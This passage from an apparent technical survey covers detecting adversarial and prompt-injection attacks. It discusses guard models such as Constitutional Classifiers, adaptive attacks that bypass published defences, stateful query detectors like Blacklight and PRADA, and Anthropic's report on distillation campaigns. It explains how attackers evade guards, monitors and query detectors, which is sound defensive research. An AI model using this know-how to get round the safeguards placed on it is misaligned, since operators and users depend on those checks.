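The detector either rejects any input within ε of x or labels it correctly. It accepted x′, so the label of x′ is correct. The same reasoning applies to step 1, where the accepted point is x̂ itself.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it rejects any input within ε/2 of a point it labels differently. The resulting detector is only as accurate on ordinary images as the classifier was under attack.

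The classifier built from a detector is impractical because step 2 searches thousands of dimensions for a point that a neural network accepts, and no known method does this both quickly and reliably. But the construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr cites evidence that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data rather than computation, since adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and still do much worse on new ones. A detector that implied a far more robust classifier, even a slow one, would therefore be surprising.

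#### Checking published claims

This gives a way to compare detectors with adversarially trained classifiers, which researchers have tested far more thoroughly. If a detector's designers report its errors separately, Tramèr estimates the claimed accuracy as

100% − (false positives + missed attacks + ordinary mistakes)

For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and others, this is 100 − (20 + 19 + 5) = 56%, at a Euclidean distance of 4. The best classifier Tramèr knew of kept only 10% accuracy at a distance of 2. The same detector's MNIST tests allowed changes of 8.9. This is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so the reported success must have come from a weak attack.

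He checked 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers much better than the best then available. The table shows four of those 12, followed by the two exceptions, by Roth and others and by Jha and others.

| Detector | Dataset | Limit ε | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at ε/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 (Euclidean) | 99% | 72% |
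| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (Euclidean) | 67% | 54% |
| Miller and others | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (Euclidean) | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and others | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (Euclidean) | 56% | 10% |
| Roth and others | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha and others | ImageNet | 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. According to Tramèr, most had tested only fixed attacks, and the rest had probably used adaptive attacks that were too weak. A detector that passes this check may still be easy to break, since passing only shows that the claim is not extraordinary.

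Defences with mathematical proofs of robustness fit the theorem well, and their reported robustness cannot be the result of a weak attack. One such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A detector with a similar guarantee had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The option to reject therefore seems to let a system cope with changes about twice as large, which is a modest gain.

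### Attacks outside the theorem

The theorem covers the worst input within a stated distance. Tramèr treated results against fixed attacks as estimates of that worst case, but a designer may claim only that a detector catches attacks by people who don't know about it. That claim implies nothing about robust classification. The distance measure must also obey the inequality in the proof. The usual measure for an adversarial patch, a sticker-like area that the attacker can fill freely, doesn't obey it. The theorem also doesn't apply to a guard model that judges chatbot prompts, because the attacker has no distance limit.

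Detectors still do well against fixed attacks. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports that its method catches 96.33% of examples made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) tested a second classifier as a detector on particle-physics data, and reports that removing the examples it recognised lowered the attacks' success rate from about 70% to between 5% and 8%. The test attacks came from separately trained models and apparently did not try to evade the detector. Such a result matters to an operator whose attackers resemble the people who blurred and cropped phishing pages by hand, but it does not estimate what a determined attacker could do.

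Some recent designers do run adaptive tests of their own. *USAD* (2026), which compares a batch of images statistically with clean ones, uses PGD to find the changes that maximise

classifier's loss − detector's score

within the limit ε, so that the images fool the classifier while looking harmless to the detector.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, and tests it against this kind of attack. The researchers used BPDA, tried three weightings of the detector's score and repeated each run five times. They counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image and the detector missed it. At a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy was 20.72% to 23.39% with the detector alone. Adding a component called ATC raised this to 93.32% to 93.57%. They also ran an attack that doesn't need a weighting between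 fooling the model and evading the detector, and a gradient-free attack on the classifier.

Tramèr's check helps assess whether the higher figure is plausible. Suppose a system with these results also misclassified 5% of ordinary images. About 83% would remain after subtracting those mistakes, the 5% of false positives and the roughly 7% of successful attacks. At a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, that would imply a classifier with 83% accuracy at 4/255, a few points above the 79% that Tramèr gives as the best result without extra training data when he wrote. That result would be plausible, but the detector's score on its own shows that most of the protection would have to come from the added component.

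## Guard models for language models

A guard model is a detector that reads a language model's prompts, replies or internal signals and labels some of them as suspicious. Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover guard models, so the evidence has to come from experiments, and their results seem to conflict. Adaptive attackers got past four guard models at least 71% of the time, but attackers rarely got past one company's classifiers over thousands of hours of attempts.

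### Where a guard model sits and what it returns

An input guard checks the prompt before the language model receives it, and can also check any emails or web pages the application draws on. If the score it returns exceeds a threshold, the operator's software sends a stock refusal instead of passing the prompt on.

An output guard scores the model's reply. Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the guard has to score unfinished text. Suppose the threshold for stopping a reply is 0.5 and the scores after the first four tokens are 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.62. The software stops the reply at the fourth token, but the user has already seen the first three. A guard that scores only the reply can also miss a harmful reply whose meaning depends on the prompt. An exchange classifier avoids this by scoring the prompt and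 reply together.

A probe works on the language model's activations, the internal signals it computes for each token. It multiplies them by learned weights w, adds a constant b and converts the result to a probability:

score = sigmoid(w · activations + b)

Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, but it adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A separate guard model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

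### Training on known attacks or on a written policy

Many guard models are small classifiers built on BERT, an older language model. Their developers train them on a mix of harmless prompts, known jailbreaks and prompt injections, so the guards learn what past attacks looked like.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, starts instead from a written policy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method:

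1. Write a "constitution" that lists permitted and prohibited kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
2. Have a language model without safety training write queries in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies.
3. Multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a language model generate further attacks.
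4. Add a large pool of harmless queries, so that the guard learns what to leave alone.
5. Fine-tune language models on all of this as classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs.

When the policy changes, the developer edits the constitution and generates new data.

Scoring unfinished replies complicates the training, because each label describes a whole exchange. Two replies may open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the score for that shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this in their probe by averaging its raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot raise an alarm, and then weighting the loss at each position t by

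exp(z_t / τ) / sum over all positions s of exp(z_s / τ)

where z_t is the averaged raw score and τ was 1. If a harmful exchange had only two positions, with scores of −4 and 3, the first would get about 0.1% of the weight. The probe can thus call the harmless opening harmless without penalty. In a harmless exchange, a position with a high score takes nearly all the weight, so training punishes false alarms severely.

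### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, which typically used fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defence.

The researchers used four kinds of search:

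- Gradient methods estimate which changes to the text would help, though they remain unreliable on language.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it when they work.
- Evolutionary search keeps the best attacks so far and has a language model vary them.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with over 500 participants.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack method they thought most likely to succeed. They did not tightly limit computation, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

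| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Above 95% |
| RPO | Optimised text added to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Training against known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training against known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Guard model | Above 90% |
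| PIGuard | Guard model | 71% |
| MELON | Secret test | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |
| Data Sentinel | Secret test | Bypassed in every case |

The benchmarks differed between defences, so the table is not a ranking. Comparing old and new test results for the same defence is more informative. Fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time.

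The guard-model tests helped the attacker by giving the search the guard's confidence score as well as its decision after each attempt. With the score, an attacker can see whether a rewording helped even when the guard still blocks it, much as the Square Attack uses scores to guide its search on images. An operator can withhold the score, so the figures above 90% are for an attacker with better information than most customers of a commercial service would have.

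Withholding the score would not have been enough, though. With only limited feedback, the human participants still produced 123 successful injections under the strictest setting and hundreds across all the guards. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. That collective result is weaker evidence of what one person could do alone.

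The guards fail because an attacker can search for an input that fools the model and its detector at once, which is also why the ten image detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested failed. An earlier test of agents, which are language models that use tools such as email, had similar results. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight defences they tried, with success rates above 50%.

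### How much secrecy helps

MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by the neutral task of summarising the material that the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for that action probably came from the material and not from the user, so MELON raises an alarm. The defence depends on the attacker not knowing how this check works.

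An attacker who did not know how the defence worked succeeded 76% of the time with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, as the agent. The attacker's search had happened to find injections that took effect only in the normal run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker the defence's paper and code, the rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret therefore stopped about one attack in five.

Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text as an attack if the model fails to repeat the key. Nasr and colleagues found text that passed this check and still switched the target model to a different task. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

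### Injections that read like ordinary business text

Many of the successful injections contained nothing openly harmful and no obvious attempt to override the user. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a guard could not flag such injections, especially out of context, without also flagging harmless text far more often.

A supplier that has changed banks and a thief can send identically worded emails asking for an invoice to be paid into a new account. A guard model that reads only the text has to give both emails the same score, because they differ in who sent them and what the user wants done about them, which is information the guard doesn't have.

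The argument also holds for whole populations of text. A guard's false positive rate is the chance that it flags a harmless text, and its detection rate is the chance that it flags an attack. If attacks had exactly the same distribution as harmless text, the two rates would be equal, and a guard with a 1% false positive rate would catch 1% of attacks however well its developers had trained it.

Real attackers cannot imitate ordinary text perfectly, because their text has to ask for something that serves them. But office documents often contain requests for action. If one document in 10,000 contains an injection and 1% of harmless documents contain a request of the same kind, a guard that flags every such request will stop about 100 harmless documents for each attack it catches.

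Guarding against chemical-weapons information is easier in this respect. For an attack to succeed, the reply must contain dangerous details in a form the attacker can use, and ordinary replies seldom do. This may partly explain why the best results for guard models come from that field.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues, mostly Anthropic staff, report on two systems whose drawbacks differ greatly. To test the prototype, Anthropic ran a prize programme through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. Participants tried to get answers to ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it held at least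 half the detail an unguarded model would give.

Sharma and colleagues estimate the effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. When answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's, no participant obtained more than six, even with all of that person's reports combined. One apparent complete success relied on a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the guard had raised its flag.

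The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. A guard that strict would block many attacks even if it were poor at telling them apart from harmless requests.

The improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the same work, reports an automated test of this version in which 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the guards. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, a difference that was not statistically significant, and computation rose by 23.7%. The small rise in refusals was therefore measured on a different system from the one that people attacked for thousands of hours.

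A public challenge in February 2025 tested a guarded model with eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could have investigated repeat offenders and retrained the classifiers. Both points are fair, but a guard that needs retraining during an attack depends on someone noticing the attack.

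### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced the main weaknesses to using separate guards for inputs and outputs. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. Others got the model to disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the prompt.

These disguises make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that people could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

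An exchange classifier addressed the weakness but cost 50% more to run. The researchers then put a cheaper classifier in front of it, which passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final system a probe takes that first position. It screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and for those exchanges the decision rests on

0.55 × probe's raw score + 0.45 × classifier's raw score

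The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, earlier design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
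| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well supported. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses about 1% of the computation needed to run the model it protects. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about four vulnerabilities, so finding only one could easily be luck. The questions, the prizes and the protected models also changed between tests.

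Anthropic describes the refusal rate as 87% lower than the original's, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025. The new rate is only about a third lower than that of the researchers' rebuilt version of the earlier design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

Participants in the prize programme spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They also found none in the version with two classifiers in sequence, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) then reported successful automated attacks on Constitutional Classifiers, using 660,000 queries, and on the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5, using 800,000.

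The twelve-defence study and the Constitutional Classifiers results appear to conflict partly because they use different measures. Nasr and colleagues count the share of cases in which a search eventually succeeded, while Cunningham and colleagues count discoveries per thousand attempts. Constitutional Classifiers have also failed if the test is whether anyone eventually got through, but they made each attempt much less likely to succeed. Their attackers also had a harder goal, because a weapons programme needs many correct answers, while one successful injection can be enough to steal a file.

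### One attempt and fifteen

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much results depend on the number of attempts. Its benchmark has 21 office-like tasks, such as reviewing a paper or drafting replies to support tickets, in which the attacker controls part of the input. The defenders were language models acting as agents, without a separate guard model. Each of three models attacked all three, including itself, five times per task, for 945 contests in total. The attacker had up to 15 attempts per contest and could use every earlier reply, while the defender had no record of earlier attempts.

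| Defender | Attacks that succeeded in round 1 | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds. A test limited to single attempts would have found almost nothing wrong with any of the three. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so the figures in the right-hand column are not upper limits.

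Extra attempts alone don't explain the increase. On three of the tasks, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers with the same 15 attempts but no record of them won none.

The success of an attack also depended heavily on its target. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. The inputs worked again on the same defender in 67.2% of trials and on a different one in 11.8%. A list of attacks collected on one model is therefore a weak test of another, which is a reason to discount the near-zero attack success rates reported for many guard models on such lists.

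On six tasks, the researchers added a paragraph telling the defending agent to distrust later additions that contradict the main document. This gives the agent a rule about the source of text, which it could not get from the wording of an injection. The attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. On two tasks where the attacker invokes invented authority, successes fell from 13 and 10 in 45 to zero. On a task where the agent leaks another user's password, they stayed at 18 in 45. The rule would also lead an agent to ignore a genuine correction.

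Memory also helped the defender. In a further test on three tasks, attackers won 57.4% of contests against a defender that retained no earlier attempts and 31.5% against one that saw the whole exchange. All of the attacker's attempts arrived in a single conversation, which gave the defender with memory an advantage that operators often lack.

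## Detecting an attack across many queries

Stateful detection compares each incoming query with the operator's record of earlier ones. This record gives the detector the kind of memory that helped the defenders in Jain and colleagues' experiment. The method aims to detect an attack while the attacker is still searching, even if no single query looks suspicious.

Query attacks such as HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack search in small steps, so they send many similar images. Honest customers seldom send hundreds of nearly identical images. A detector that relies on this difference has to link the queries that belong to one attack, and it can't detect an attack that doesn't query the target.

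### Measuring the distance to earlier queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, designed a detector for a service that returns only labels and requires every customer to open an account. It handles each query in four steps:

1. Encode the image as 256 numbers, using a neural network called a similarity encoder.
2. Measure the distance from this code to the codes of the same customer's earlier queries, and average the 50 smallest distances.
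3. If the average is below a threshold, flag the query as part of an attack.
4. Store the code for later comparisons, or clear the customer's record if the query was flagged.

The operator then closes a flagged account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries. The random delay keeps the attacker from telling which query triggered the flag.

The encoder is there because distances between raw pixels are easy to manipulate. Adding 0.05 to every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image only brightens it slightly, but moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.05 × √3072, or 2.77. To make the encoder ignore such changes, Chen and colleagues trained it on pairs of images to minimise

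‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the codes of an image and a rotated, shifted or otherwise altered copy of it, and training pulls these codes together. The codes e₃ and e₄ belong to two different images, and training pushes them apart until the distance between them is at least m, which is about 3.2.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if a customer sent them all in random order. That is 50 false alarms in 50,000 queries, and an honest customer could lose an account over any of them. The researchers acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate.

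They first tested the detector on two attacks that were not designed to evade it: NES, which estimates a gradient from random samples around a point, and the Boundary Attack. Both eventually succeeded on every image, but NES triggered 6,377 detections per adversarial example and the Boundary Attack triggered 288. Both attacks were detected about once every 51 queries, nearly the fastest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison.

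### Disguised queries

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to make related queries look unrelated, which Chen and colleagues call query blinding. The attacker sends an altered version of an image x, such as a brighter copy, that the model should label the same way, and treats the answer as the label of x. Chen and colleagues also trained a network that turned one image into versions that were far apart but kept the same label.

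The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 0.05. Detections are averages per adversarial example. All the attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong label except the last, which targeted the next most likely label, an easier goal.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| NES with large brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 |
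| NES with learned alterations | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Boundary Attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,700 | 288 |
| Boundary Attack with learned alterations | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |
| Substitute model trained on spread-out queries | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

Replacing the encoder with raw pixel distances reduced detections from 481 to 60 for NES with large brightness changes, and from 97 to 12 for NES with learned alterations.

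This protection depends partly on secrecy. The attacker cannot query the encoder directly and can only observe which accounts get closed. Chen and colleagues calculate that the attacker can learn at most about 5.6 bits of information per account from this signal. But they did not try training the alterations against a substitute encoder, which they suggest could improve the attack. Adversarial examples often transfer between classifiers, so disguises may also transfer between encoders.

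### Counting flagged queries

Researchers usually compare query attacks by the total number of queries. Debenedetti and others (2023) proposed counting the flagged queries instead. This measure suits a service that bans accounts, because the attacker pays for every query but can also lose an account over a flagged one.

The two measures can rank attacks differently. The unmodified Boundary Attack needed 14,700 queries, and the version with learned alterations needed 34,200. At the $1.50 per 1,000 queries that Google's image service charged in 2019, these cost about $22 and $51. But the altered version triggered 48 fewer detections. If the attacker must buy a new account after each detection, the altered version is cheaper overall when an account costs more than about 61 cents, ignoring failed attempts.

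Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who wants to keep a single account and knows when the next query would trigger a detection. If the operator deletes queries after 100 hours, the attacker can wait that long before each such query. For the attack with 97 detections, this takes 9,700 hours, more than a year. If the operator instead keeps the latest 10,000 queries, the attacker can push them out of the record by sending 10,000 unrelated images. Doing this 97 times raises the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to about $1,500. The operator needs only 5.5 gigabytes to store 100 hours of queries, even from a customer who sends 1,800 a minute without a break.

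These costs deter someone who wants to get one picture past a filter for amusement, but they would matter less to an attacker with a lot of money or cheap accounts.

### One record for all accounts

In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) argue that banning accounts can't stop a persistent attacker. In one of their examples, the earlier detector flagged six of an attack's 328 queries. The attacker moved to a new account after each detection, and the service answered the other 322 queries, which was enough for the attack to succeed. An attacker who knows that the detector needs about 50 queries could also send only 30 from each account and never trigger it.

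Their defence, Blacklight, therefore compares each query with those from all customers and refuses to answer the ones it flags. This requires a much faster comparison. With a million stored queries, the detector of Chen and colleagues took 12 seconds to check each new one, while the classifier itself took 0.05 seconds. Blacklight took 0.004 to 0.008 seconds, because it replaces the distance calculation with a lookup of fingerprints:

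1. Add a secret random number, the salt, to each colour value and round the result down to a coarse level.
2. Write the image as one long row of these levels and take every run of 20 consecutive values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs.
3. Apply a one-way hash function to each run. This turns it into a number that changes completely if any value in the run changes, and from which nobody can feasibly recover the run.
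4. Keep the 50 largest of these numbers as the image's fingerprint.
5. Flag the image if its fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with any stored fingerprint.

The rounding hides small changes. With a salt of 40 and levels 50 units wide, colour values of 130 and 133 become 170 and 173, which both fall in level 3. If an attacker pushes one value into a different level, at most 20 of the 3,053 runs change. On average, this removes about a third of one number from the fingerprint, so the image still matches. Changing the level of many values across the image would break the match.

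Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with eight attacks on four image datasets. It detected every attack, usually within eight queries. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for four of the attacks.

| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Queries needed without it | Queries before detection | Share of queries flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES, using scores | 100% | 12,621 | 2 | 98.3% |
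| HopSkipJump | 100% | 1,205 | 7 | 97.1% |
| SurFree | 100% | 1,396 | 8 | 96.8% |
| Boundary Attack | 95% | 6,082 | 25 | 64.4% |

When Blacklight refused to answer flagged queries, none of the eight attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries on any dataset. The share of queries flagged matters more here than how quickly the first one is flagged, because each answered query gives the attacker some information.

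#### False alarms

Blacklight flagged 0.37% of a million random ImageNet photographs and 1.74% of celebrity video frames, which resemble each other much more. Li and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderation systems process about 300 million images a day. At 0.37%, that would mean about 1.1 million false alarms daily. Each would deny a customer one answer, a much smaller penalty than closing their account.

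The tests on similar images excluded exact duplicates. A picture that thousands of people upload would match its own stored fingerprint, so a real service would have to treat duplicates separately. It could return the earlier answer, which would give an attacker no new information.

A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest queries. Designers usually choose the threshold and the features it applies to by trial and error. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) instead derive upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of features. If honest customers send similar images, a better encoder can't entirely remove the trade-off.

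#### Adaptive attacks on Blacklight

Li and colleagues also tried to evade their own defence, Blacklight. When they allowed a root-mean-square change to the image of 0.2, four times the usual limit in their tests, Blacklight detected only 40% of HopSkipJump and Boundary attacks on CIFAR-10. Lowering the match threshold from 25 to 15 restored detection of the Boundary Attack to 95%, but left detection of HopSkipJump at 40% and raised the false positive rate to 0.74%.

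A more specialised attack altered at least one value in every run of pixels so that the fingerprints no longer matched. It succeeded up to 25% of the time without the salt but never with it, even when the attacker knew the width of the levels and the length of the runs. With the salt, the queries escaped detection, but the alterations were so large that the answers no longer described the boundary near the original image, and the search did not converge.

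This suggested a dilemma for attackers, whose queries must be far enough apart to escape detection but close enough together to be informative. Feng and others (2023) later defeated the leading stateful defences with adaptive attacks, so the zero success rates in Blacklight's evaluation apply only to the attacks its designers tried.

### Attackers who don't search on the target

A defender cannot use query records to detect a search that the attacker runs on their own computer. In a transfer attack, the target may receive only the finished adversarial example, so there are no similar earlier queries to compare it with. Chen and colleagues therefore propose combining their detector with Tramèr and colleagues' method of training on adversarial examples from other models. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the success rate of a transferred single-step attack from 73.8% to 14.4% but raised the error rate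 on unattacked images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

Some attackers don't care which image the model gets wrong. The study's classifier was 92% accurate, so someone sending ordinary, unrelated photographs could expect a mistake in about 13 queries. Nothing about these queries would trigger a stateful detector.

A transfer attack requires a suitable substitute model. If the attacker has to train one on the target's answers, the operator can look for signs of model extraction in the attacker's queries.

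### Extraction and the pattern of distances

*PRADA* (2018) proposes a detector for extraction attacks. The attacker wants to learn the model's behaviour everywhere, so the queries need not cluster around one image. But many extraction attacks, including Papernot and colleagues', start with a few natural images and create the rest by changing existing ones by a fixed distance. PRADA checks the distances between queries for signs of this procedure.

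For each new query, PRADA finds the nearest earlier query from the same customer that received the same label, and records the distance. (To save memory, it compares the query with only a subset of the earlier ones.) Distances between a customer's ordinary images should roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. An attack that moves images by a fixed step produces many distances of the same size, which appear as a spike. Once it has more than 100 distances x₁, …, xₙ, PRADA removes extreme values and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, a standard test for a normal distribution:

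W = (sum over i of aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / sum over i of (xᵢ − mean)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, and the constants aᵢ come from the expected values of a sorted sample from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a normal distribution, and PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold.

On an MNIST classifier, PRADA with a threshold of 0.96 detected Papernot and colleagues' attack after 120 queries, of which the first 100 were natural images. It detected a stronger attack, which PRADA's designers had developed, after 130 queries. It raised no false alarms on the simulated honest traffic.

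Even so, fast detection can come too late to prevent the theft. The stronger attack's copy had an agreement score of 82.9% with the target after the 100 natural images, compared with 97.9% after 102,400 queries. Stopping the attack early did more to prevent adversarial examples from transferring. Of those aimed at a particular wrong label, 6.5% transferred from the early copy, compared with 39.3% from the final one.

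On a classifier for German road signs, a threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed the stronger attack. A threshold of 0.94 detected that attack after 440 queries, but caused many false alarms when the simulated customer was a car photographing each sign repeatedly as it approached. These legitimate photographs also produce an unusual pattern of distances.

An attacker can hide the spike by adding dummy queries that fill out the bell curve. PRADA's designers estimate that this takes 3 to 10 dummy queries for every useful one. They treat this as a minimum because they chose suitable distances without producing images to match them. Several methods they tried for producing such images failed. An attacker can also defeat PRADA by splitting the queries among enough accounts, because PRADA analyses each customer separately.

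Other extraction attacks don't produce the spike at all. KnockoffNets sends natural images from an unrelated dataset and trains a copy of the model on the answers. *D-ADD* (2025) simulated this by sending pictures of clothing to a digit classifier, and reports that PRADA could not reliably distinguish these queries from legitimate ones.

### Copying campaigns against Claude

Operators of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. Blacklight's designers adapted their fingerprints to a classifier of film reviews, where attacks change a few words at a time. They tried three attacks, and the adapted version detected each one at its second query, with 0.49% false positives. But people who copy a chatbot by distillation can send many different tasks, each of which an honest customer might also send, instead of repeatedly varying one sentence.

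Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of copying Claude's capabilities in this way. Anthropic says the developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main capabilities targeted |
| --- | --- | --- |
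| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

These figures and the attribution come from Anthropic, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported them as the company's claims. Anthropic competes with the three developers, and in its post it also uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

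The reported totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an honest programmer could also reach. Anthropic says the developers bought access through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that gets banned. One such network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. If the company is right, accounts are much easier to obtain than Chen, Carlini and Wagner hoped when they considered 97 closed accounts a serious obstacle.

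Anthropic says it looked for variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow capability. In its example, the prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which seems harmless on its own. DeepSeek's accounts also had synchronised timing, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods.

Repeated prompts would be weak evidence on their own, because many legitimate applications also send thousands of similar prompts by putting the same instructions in front of every customer's question. To attribute the campaigns, Anthropic used network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and that the request data in another campaign matched the public profiles of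 senior Moonshot staff.

The company says it has responded with classifiers that recognise copying patterns, including prompts meant to draw out Claude's step-by-step reasoning, and with tools that look for coordination among accounts. It shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the resellers had often exploited, and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models.

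Anthropic does not report how many honest accounts these methods flag, or how many exchanges each developer had completed before Anthropic noticed. It says it detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Banning accounts during a campaign can limit further copying, but Anthropic can't take back the answers it has already given.

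## Detection-and-response products: monitoring, alerts and mitigation

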